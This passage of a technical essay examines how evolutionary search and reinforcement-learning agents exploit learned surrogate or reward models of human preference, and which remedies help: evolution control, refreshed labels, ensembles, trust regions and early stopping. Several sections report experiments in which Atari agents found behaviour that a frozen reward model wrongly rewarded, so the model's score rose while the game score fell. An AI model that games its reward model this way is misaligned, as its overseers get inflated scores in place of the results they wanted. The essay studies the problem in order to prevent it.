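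With a population of 16 over 15 steps (240 pictures), evolution reached higher scores than random search and a simple local search. But Ma and colleagues' local search, which tried two neighbours at a time, raised the aesthetic score only to 6.33, compared with 6.38 for random search. As in the chair-leg example, how far repeated selection goes depends on its step size.

However, Jajal and colleagues compared the methods by the same scores that guided them, so a higher score could mean better pictures or more successful exploitation. *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025) is more informative because it guides evolution with ImageReward and CLIPScore but also evaluates the pictures with the aesthetic score and HPSv2, another model of human preference. The extra scores provide the second-model check described earlier, though all four models may make the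 same mistakes.

### When people judged the result

Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, evolved abstract pictures using either a learned score or human ratings as fitness. Their generator was a network, trained on 81,444 artworks, that turns 100 random numbers into a picture. Both versions evolved 15 pictures for 25 generations from the same starting population. In the automatic version, NIMA, a network trained on ratings of more than 250,000 photographs, scored the pictures. In the interactive version, five people rated every picture from 1 to 10, and the average was its fitness.

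The NIMA score rose quickly in the automatic runs and then levelled off. Hall and Yaman took ten of the best pictures from each version, paired them with random pictures from the generator, and asked 31 new people which picture in each pair they liked better.

| Pictures compared with random ones | Share of choices in their favour |
|---|---|
| Best of the automatic evolution | 49% |
| Best of the interactive evolution | 60% |

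People saw no improvement in the pictures that NIMA rated highest. Those pictures were mostly blurred, while the interactive version produced sharper outlines and more varied colours.

This is the most direct evidence here that evolution can raise a learned score of human taste without pleasing people. It doesn't clearly show overoptimization, because nobody compared pictures from the middle of the run, so a score of 49% at the end could mean that quality never changed or that it rose and then fell back to where it began.

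A smaller test favours the first explanation. Mutation in both versions used a short local search that tried 100 small changes and kept only those that improved NIMA's score. When people compared 20 random pictures with the results of this search, they preferred the results 51% of the time on average, with a range of 10% to 77% across pictures. NIMA had been trained on photographs, and its score seems to have been almost unrelated to what people liked in these pictures, even before evolution had gone far. This is the more ordinary of the failures described at the start, in which the critic never learned the relevant taste.

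The 60% for the interactive version may not be due to evolution. The ten pictures were among the highest rated of about 375, so they might have beaten random pictures anyway. The automatic version's pictures were likewise among those NIMA rated highest, but that didn't help them. Both versions also used NIMA in mutation, so the main difference between them was whether people or NIMA chose the parents.

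### What a hundred judgements can support

A surrogate for one selector has far less data than any of these models, so it may be too weak to produce even the early rise. To see what a weak surrogate is worth, suppose that its errors are random, and that surrogate score and true preference are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The surrogate then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

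If Gao's surrogates were calibrated, their accuracy after 2,000 comparisons was at most 56%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. When a surrogate with that correlation picks the best of 1,875 random candidates, its pick is on average 0.64 standard deviations better than a random candidate. A person who picks the better of two random candidates gains 0.56 standard deviations, so the early rise exists but is only slightly larger than the gain from one human choice.

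It is fairer to compare the surrogate with what the selector could do directly with the same effort. With 100 error-free choices in a knockout, the selector finds the best of 101 candidates, which is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. To match that by filtering 1,875 candidates, the surrogate would need a correlation of about 0.73 and an accuracy of 76%.

Evolution can make better use of a weak surrogate because small gains add up. With a correlation of 0.19 and tournaments of two, each generation gains about 0.11 standard deviations, or 2.6 over 25 generations if the population's spread and the surrogate's accuracy stay constant. But accuracy is unlikely to stay constant as the population moves away from the judged candidates.

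The 2,000 mark shouldn't be applied to interactive evolution, because Gao's surrogates had to judge text on a wide range of subjects. The synthetic fitness needed only about 34 evaluated strings to order 32-bit OneMax correctly, and TAU's comparator learned a triangle from a few screens of drawings. The number of judgements a surrogate needs depends on how many features it has to weigh and how well those features describe the person's taste. A surrogate with nine good features may do much better than chance after 100 choices, but one that has to learn from raw pixels almost certainly won't.

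The formula that Aouad and colleagues fitted doesn't answer the question either, because it has a free constant and 100 comparisons is far below the range they tested. Their smallest case, with 600 comparisons, came from only two prompts and gave the surrogate a single training update. They also prove an upper limit on the possible gain, which is 3.3 standard deviations for 100 comparisons about one task and 5.2 for 300,000. But the proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so a comparison gives no information about answers that weren't in it. Surrogates in interactive evolution are useful only because similar candidates tend to have similar appeal, so they could exceed this limit, or fail badly by generalizing in the wrong direction.

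Interactive sessions may not produce smooth curves like Gao's, even if the overall pattern is the same. Gao's curves are averages over many prompts, while a session is one person working on one problem, more like the single question about the sponge. A selector might see a good screen, then two bad ones, then a good one, with no clear peak at which to stop.

The accuracy of such a surrogate is also hard to measure in advance. If an experimenter sets aside 20 of 100 choices for testing, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Distinguishing 56% accuracy from chance with reasonable confidence takes about 280 held-out choices, nearly three times the session's total.

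## Tests of remedies

If new judgements correct a search that went wrong with a fixed surrogate, and nothing else has changed, the fixed surrogate probably caused the error. Engineers ran tests like this on evolutionary search around 2000, using objectives that a computer can calculate. Reward-model researchers ran similar tests in 2017 and 2018.

### Evolution control

In engineering, a surrogate usually replaces a slow calculation rather than a person. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that evolution converges to the wrong design if the surrogate has false optima. Their remedy, evolution control, uses the original fitness function for some evaluations and the surrogate for the rest.

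*Approximate fitness functions*, Honda Research Institute Europe's patent on the method, describes what happens without control. The inventors trained a small neural network on 600 points from an earlier evolutionary run on the Ackley function, a bumpy surface whose lowest point is at (0, 0). The network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and evolution converged to it. On the Rosenbrock function, which is shaped like a curved valley, the network's lowest point was where the true values were very high.

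Adding 150 random points to the training data removed the false minima from both problems, but these had only two variables. With 12 variables, the inventors added 450 random points to 1,000 others, and evolution still went to the wrong place, even though the network fitted its training data well. Splitting each variable's range in half gives 4,096 regions, so 1,450 points leave most of them empty.

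The inventors then tested control by individual on the 12-variable Ackley function. Each generation had 12 candidates, of which three became parents. The true function evaluated some candidates and the network evaluated the rest. When the program chose candidates for true evaluation at random, it needed at least nine to converge correctly. When it chose the ones that the network rated highest, five were enough for the reported score to be close to the true one, and more than seven gave a near-optimal result.

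Retraining the network on the checked candidates helped further. With retraining, checking two candidates per generation gave a correct reported score, but finding a good solution still required checking about half of each generation. On the Rosenbrock function, retraining reduced the checks needed from six to five. These results are averages of ten runs.

Checking without retraining corrects only the candidates checked, which is inefficient if the surrogate overrates a whole region. If every unchecked candidate there outscores every checked one, evolution will select three unchecked parents until the program has checked at least ten of the 12 candidates. With retraining, one bad result can lower the scores of all similar candidates.

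Control by generation uses the true function for every candidate in some generations and for none in the others. The patent says that more than half of the generations should generally use the true function if the surrogate has false optima. Jin warns in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that a fixed schedule can make the search oscillate when the surrogate's errors are large. The patent's adaptive version measures the surrogate's error on the checked generations and, if the error is large, checks more generations in the next cycle. Honda used this approach for turbine blades. One simulation can take hours, but a network of computers can run many at once, whereas a person has to judge candidates one after another.

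None of these objectives was a person's preference. Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005) also used test functions when they compared four forms of individual control in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*. Checking these proportions of designs would be impractical for a person anyway. Half of the 1,875 designs that TAU evaluates between screens would require about 940 judgements, and TAU shows its user at most 15 designs.

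Jin and Rasheed (2005), in *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, say that checking about half of the candidates guarantees correct convergence. Their evidence is the ten-run average on the Ackley function, and they say that rigorous theory is still needed. The number of checks needed might rise with the difficulty of the problem.

Retraining the surrogate infrequently may not help. The patent describes an earlier experiment in which the program checked the fittest candidate every 50 generations and retrained a neural network with the result. The network still misled evolution when the true fitness landscape was complex. Jin's survey lists GP-Music among the systems with no evolution control.

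### Replacing a tired user

Variable substitution adapts evolution control to interactive evolution. At first the user judges every candidate. Once the surrogate is accurate enough, it scores a growing share of them. When the user is too tired, it scores them all. The share is

ρ = exp(−(E/F)(ε − T))

where E is the surrogate's error on candidates the user has rated, F is the top of the rating scale, T is the user's estimated fatigue, and ε is the fatigue threshold. The estimate of T rises with the number of generations, the time the user spends judging, the share of candidates they judge, and how similar the candidates are.

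When T reaches ε, the exponent becomes zero and ρ becomes 1, so the surrogate does all the scoring for a tired user, however large its error. The formula also gives the surrogate a large share before then. If ε is 0.8 and E is a tenth of the rating scale, the surrogate scores 92% of the candidates for a fresh user, or seven out of eight after rounding down. If E is half the scale, it still scores five out of eight.

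In the last phase, the program also multiplies the population by one, two or three, using a larger multiplier when the surrogate is more accurate. Search therefore gets more candidates to choose from just as the person leaves. Gong, Yao and Yuan (2009), in *Interactive Genetic Algorithms with Individual Fitness not Assigned by Human*, warn that in any such handover, a surrogate that hasn't learned the user's preference can make unsatisfactory solutions pass for satisfactory ones.

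Thirty people tested variable substitution in a program for designing dresses. When they looked for a pink summer dress, the substitution reduced the average number of judgements from 248 to 55 and the number of generations from 31 to 12. Enlarging the population in the last phase reduced the generations further, to 10. But these comparisons didn't include the users' ratings of the final dresses.

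A smaller test with sixteen people came closer to checking the surrogate, because the users also rated the dresses it had scored. Evolution did not use those ratings. The surrogate's error rose early in the run and fell later, which is evidence against growing exploitation. But the surrogate scored only four of the eight dresses in each generation, so the test covered the mixed phase and not the phase without a user.

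The search would probably have had little chance to exploit the surrogate in the last phase too. The encoding allowed only 4,096 dresses, and the surrogate fully replaced the user in the eighth generation. Even with 24 dresses per generation, the surrogate would have scored fewer than a hundred after that in an average run. The same handover would be much riskier before a run of thousands of evaluations.

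### Frozen and refreshed reward models

The endless Pong rallies came from an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues compared labels collected only at the start with labels collected throughout training. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels in both versions, so fatigue or a change of taste can't explain the difference. The early labels covered only the behavior of an untrained agent.

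Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested reward models that had already been trained on later agent behaviour. Their agents learned nine games from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start and the rest during training. Most comparisons again came from a program with access to the game score. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

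The new agent should have learned more easily, because it had a finished reward model from the beginning. But it did not score significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, and it scored much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers plotted one run for each of these three games. In each run, the reward model's score kept rising while the game score fell sharply, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded. Gao and colleagues later measured this pattern in language models.

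Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that a shortage of labels explains the exploitation. The frozen model of Ibarz and colleagues was trained on every label from a successful run, which is more than the refreshed model had for most of that run. Those labels had corrected the errors that the first agent found, but a new agent could find others. A surrogate trained in a successful interactive session may likewise be unsafe to reuse in a new search, even for the same person.

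Refreshing the reward model with new labels didn't entirely prevent exploitation. The game score sometimes dropped for a while as the reward model's score rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Once the bad behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips to be judged, and new labels could correct the model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen models and concluded that continuing feedback was effective in these games.

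Both experiments are old and used small networks and games with a known score. They support refreshing the model as a remedy, but they don't show how often a current reward model or a surrogate model of a person would need it. Freezing the model did no comparable harm in six of the nine games.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If no one can check a candidate, several surrogates may still give a warning by disagreeing about it. Jin and Rasheed report a good correlation between the error of a neural-network ensemble and the spread of its members' predictions. They suggest accepting a prediction only if the spread is below a threshold. Another option is to subtract a penalty and have the search maximize

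s(x) − kσ(x)

where σ(x) is the estimated uncertainty and k sets the size of the penalty.

A Gaussian process supplies its own σ. In the chair-leg example, a Gaussian process with a length scale of 2 led search to a false optimum. The table shows the effect of a penalty if the process has a prior standard deviation of 1.

| Penalty k | Final x | True preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | −0.56 |
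| 1 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.90 |

Even with k = 2, the result is slightly worse than the design at x = 0.5, which the selector had already scored at 0.75. The penalty is too weak because the model underestimates its errors. At x = 2.25, its standard deviation is 0.51, but its actual error is 2.77, more than five times as large. A very large penalty would not help either, because it would keep search at x = 0.5.

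An ensemble can be even more overconfident. Ten straight lines fitted to the same two exact judgements are identical, so they all give the same prediction at x = 3, where each is wrong by 7.5. Adding more lines wouldn't help. Christiano and colleagues gave each of their three networks a different random sample of the labels, but such samples overlap heavily and all come from the same clips. Nguyen and colleagues found that even networks with different designs can share errors.

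The sign of the uncertainty term also matters. Jin's survey describes an engineering method that makes uncertain candidates more attractive to encourage exploration, and reports better results, especially on functions with many peaks. This works because the true function evaluates the chosen candidates next, so an overrated one wastes one evaluation. A surrogate that runs alone for many generations needs to penalize uncertainty instead, because evolution would build on an overrated candidate before anyone noticed the mistake.

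### Choosing what to show

Researchers can also use disagreement among surrogates to choose the next question, as Schmidt and Lipson did. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed human raters the pairs on which their networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice, and the ensemble slowed down training, so they stopped using it.

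In tests of evolution control, checking the candidates that the surrogate rated highest worked much better than checking random ones, which supports TAU's approach of showing the highest-rated designs. Jin's survey also describes a separate comparison of ways to collect new training data, in which re-evaluating the top-rated candidates gave the best results. No experiment here directly compares top-rated candidates with those that cause the most disagreement, and none of the results for top-rated candidates involved people.

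The top candidates are also often variants of one design, and judging 15 of them gives the surrogate little more information than judging one. Jin and Rasheed describe avoiding this by grouping similar candidates and checking the best of each group. This still misses candidates that the surrogate underrates, so the selector may never see a style they would have loved.

Active choice of questions can also be limited to behaviour that has already been recorded. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) selects its questions from a fixed set of recordings and then trains an agent without further interaction. It reports that agents could learn new tasks that the recordings didn't explicitly show. This suits tasks where trying things out is expensive or dangerous, but no question can cover behaviour that isn't in the recordings.

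### Staying near judged candidates

A trust region is the part of the design space where search is allowed to rely on the surrogate. In the version Jin and Rasheed describe, it starts as the range of the training data, then grows when the surrogate's predictions prove accurate and shrinks when they don't.

A simpler method limits search to a box around the best design so far. The box is as wide as the range of the nearest judged designs. In the chair-leg example, the selector has judged x = 0 and x = 0.5. If the two nearest designs set the width, the box around 0.5 runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Search on the straight line goes to 0.75, where true preference is 0.94. After the selector has judged that design, the next box extends to 0.875, and the one after that to 0.9375, where true preference is over 0.99.

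This works so well partly by luck. Each step is half as long as the last, so search cannot get past x = 1, which happens to be the best design. If the selector's favourite had been at x = 2, search would have stopped halfway there. Jin and Rasheed's version also trains on the most recent evaluations to keep the surrogate from getting stuck.

The dress-design tests included a related remedy, in which the program let the surrogate score only the dresses most similar to ones the user had rated and asked the user to judge the rest. Users made 76 judgements on average, compared with 112 when the program chose at random which dresses the surrogate would score. The sixteen participants were divided among four methods, so some of this difference may come from differences between the people in each group.

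Distance is easiest to measure between genotypes, but a person judges phenotypes. In Lomas's software, for example, a candidate could be close to a favourite in genotype but look nothing like it. Measuring distance between image features would help if the features include what the selector cares about.

### Stopping early

Early stopping leaves the surrogate's errors in place and is meant to end the search before it reaches them. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule did this in their experiments, but it often stopped too soon. It also requires a known bound on how far the surrogate can differ from true preference, and nobody knows that bound for a real person.

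A fixed number of generations is a poor substitute for a limit on distance. In the chair-leg example, the population reaches the best design after about five generations with the larger mutations and about 27 with the smaller ones. The right distance is 0.75 in both cases, so the same limit would work for both mutation sizes, though it would still depend on the selector's taste.

Every few generations, the selector can compare the latest design with an earlier favourite, and the program can stop when the earlier one wins. One loss shouldn't be enough to stop it, because selectors make mistakes. Suppose the latest design is always better but the selector makes a random mistake in one comparison out of five. Over five comparisons, the chance of at least one wrong loss is 67%, while the chance of two in a row is 13%. Waiting for a second consecutive loss therefore avoids most false alarms, but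 it also lets a real decline continue until the next comparison.

Early stopping doesn't repair the surrogate, so a new search against it can exploit the same error. The comparisons that triggered the stop are useful training data, and retraining on them refreshes the surrogate.

### What a refresh costs

Refreshing has the best experimental support of these remedies, but it uses up the attention that the surrogate was meant to save. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, the 6,800 comparisons that Ibarz and colleagues used would take about six to nine hours. Someone who can judge 200 candidates before tiring, and uses 100 of those judgements to train the first surrogate, has enough left for six screens of 15 candidates.

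One way to save judgements is to collect them less often as the search goes on. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate of labelling each time the length of training doubled. Refreshing TAU every 25 generations for 1,600 generations would take 64 screens, or 960 designs. Refreshing it at generations 25, 50, 100 and so on would take seven screens, or 105 designs. But the last gap would be 800 generations, which is safe only if the search has almost stopped moving by then.

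A program can also generate some labels itself. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that clips from the expert demonstrations were better than clips of the agent's early play, which gave them two extra pairs for every initial label. This improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but worsened them in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor. An image breeder could similarly assume that the user prefers their past favourites to random images. It shouldn't assume the same about new images from a successful search, since the aim is to find something better than those favourites.

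Gong and colleagues try to make each judgement easier. The user sorts eight outfits into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the program calculates each outfit's fitness from how quickly the user placed it. They say the user can pause for a phone call as long as the order of the choices still makes sense, which is true for their tournaments because those depend only on order. But a surrogate trained to predict these fitness values would treat the pause as a large difference in preference, much as GenJam's network would have misread a mentor who tapped more often than others.

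Later judgements may also be less reliable. If mistakes are random, a choice between two candidates provides about 0.53 bits of information when the user is right 90% of the time and about 0.12 bits when the user is right 70% of the time. A user whose accuracy falls this far has to make more than four times as many choices to give the surrogate the same amount of information, when they are least willing to make them.

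More labels of the same kind won't correct systematic mistakes. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the labelling program with human contractors, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors had tried to encourage promising behaviour instead of judging only the outcome, which sometimes trapped the agent in pointless repetition. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalized dying, which the game score doesn't, so some of the apparent error there may be a difference in preference.

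If the selector's taste has changed, the new labels can be accurate and still conflict with the old ones. A surrogate trained equally on both may fit a compromise that the selector never liked. Giving recent labels more weight helps the surrogate adapt, but Soderlund and Blair found that networks trained only on recent images were much easier to fool with older ones. Before discarding old labels, the program could ask the selector to repeat a few early comparisons. If the answers are the same, the old labels are still valid, including those that correct errors found earlier in the search.
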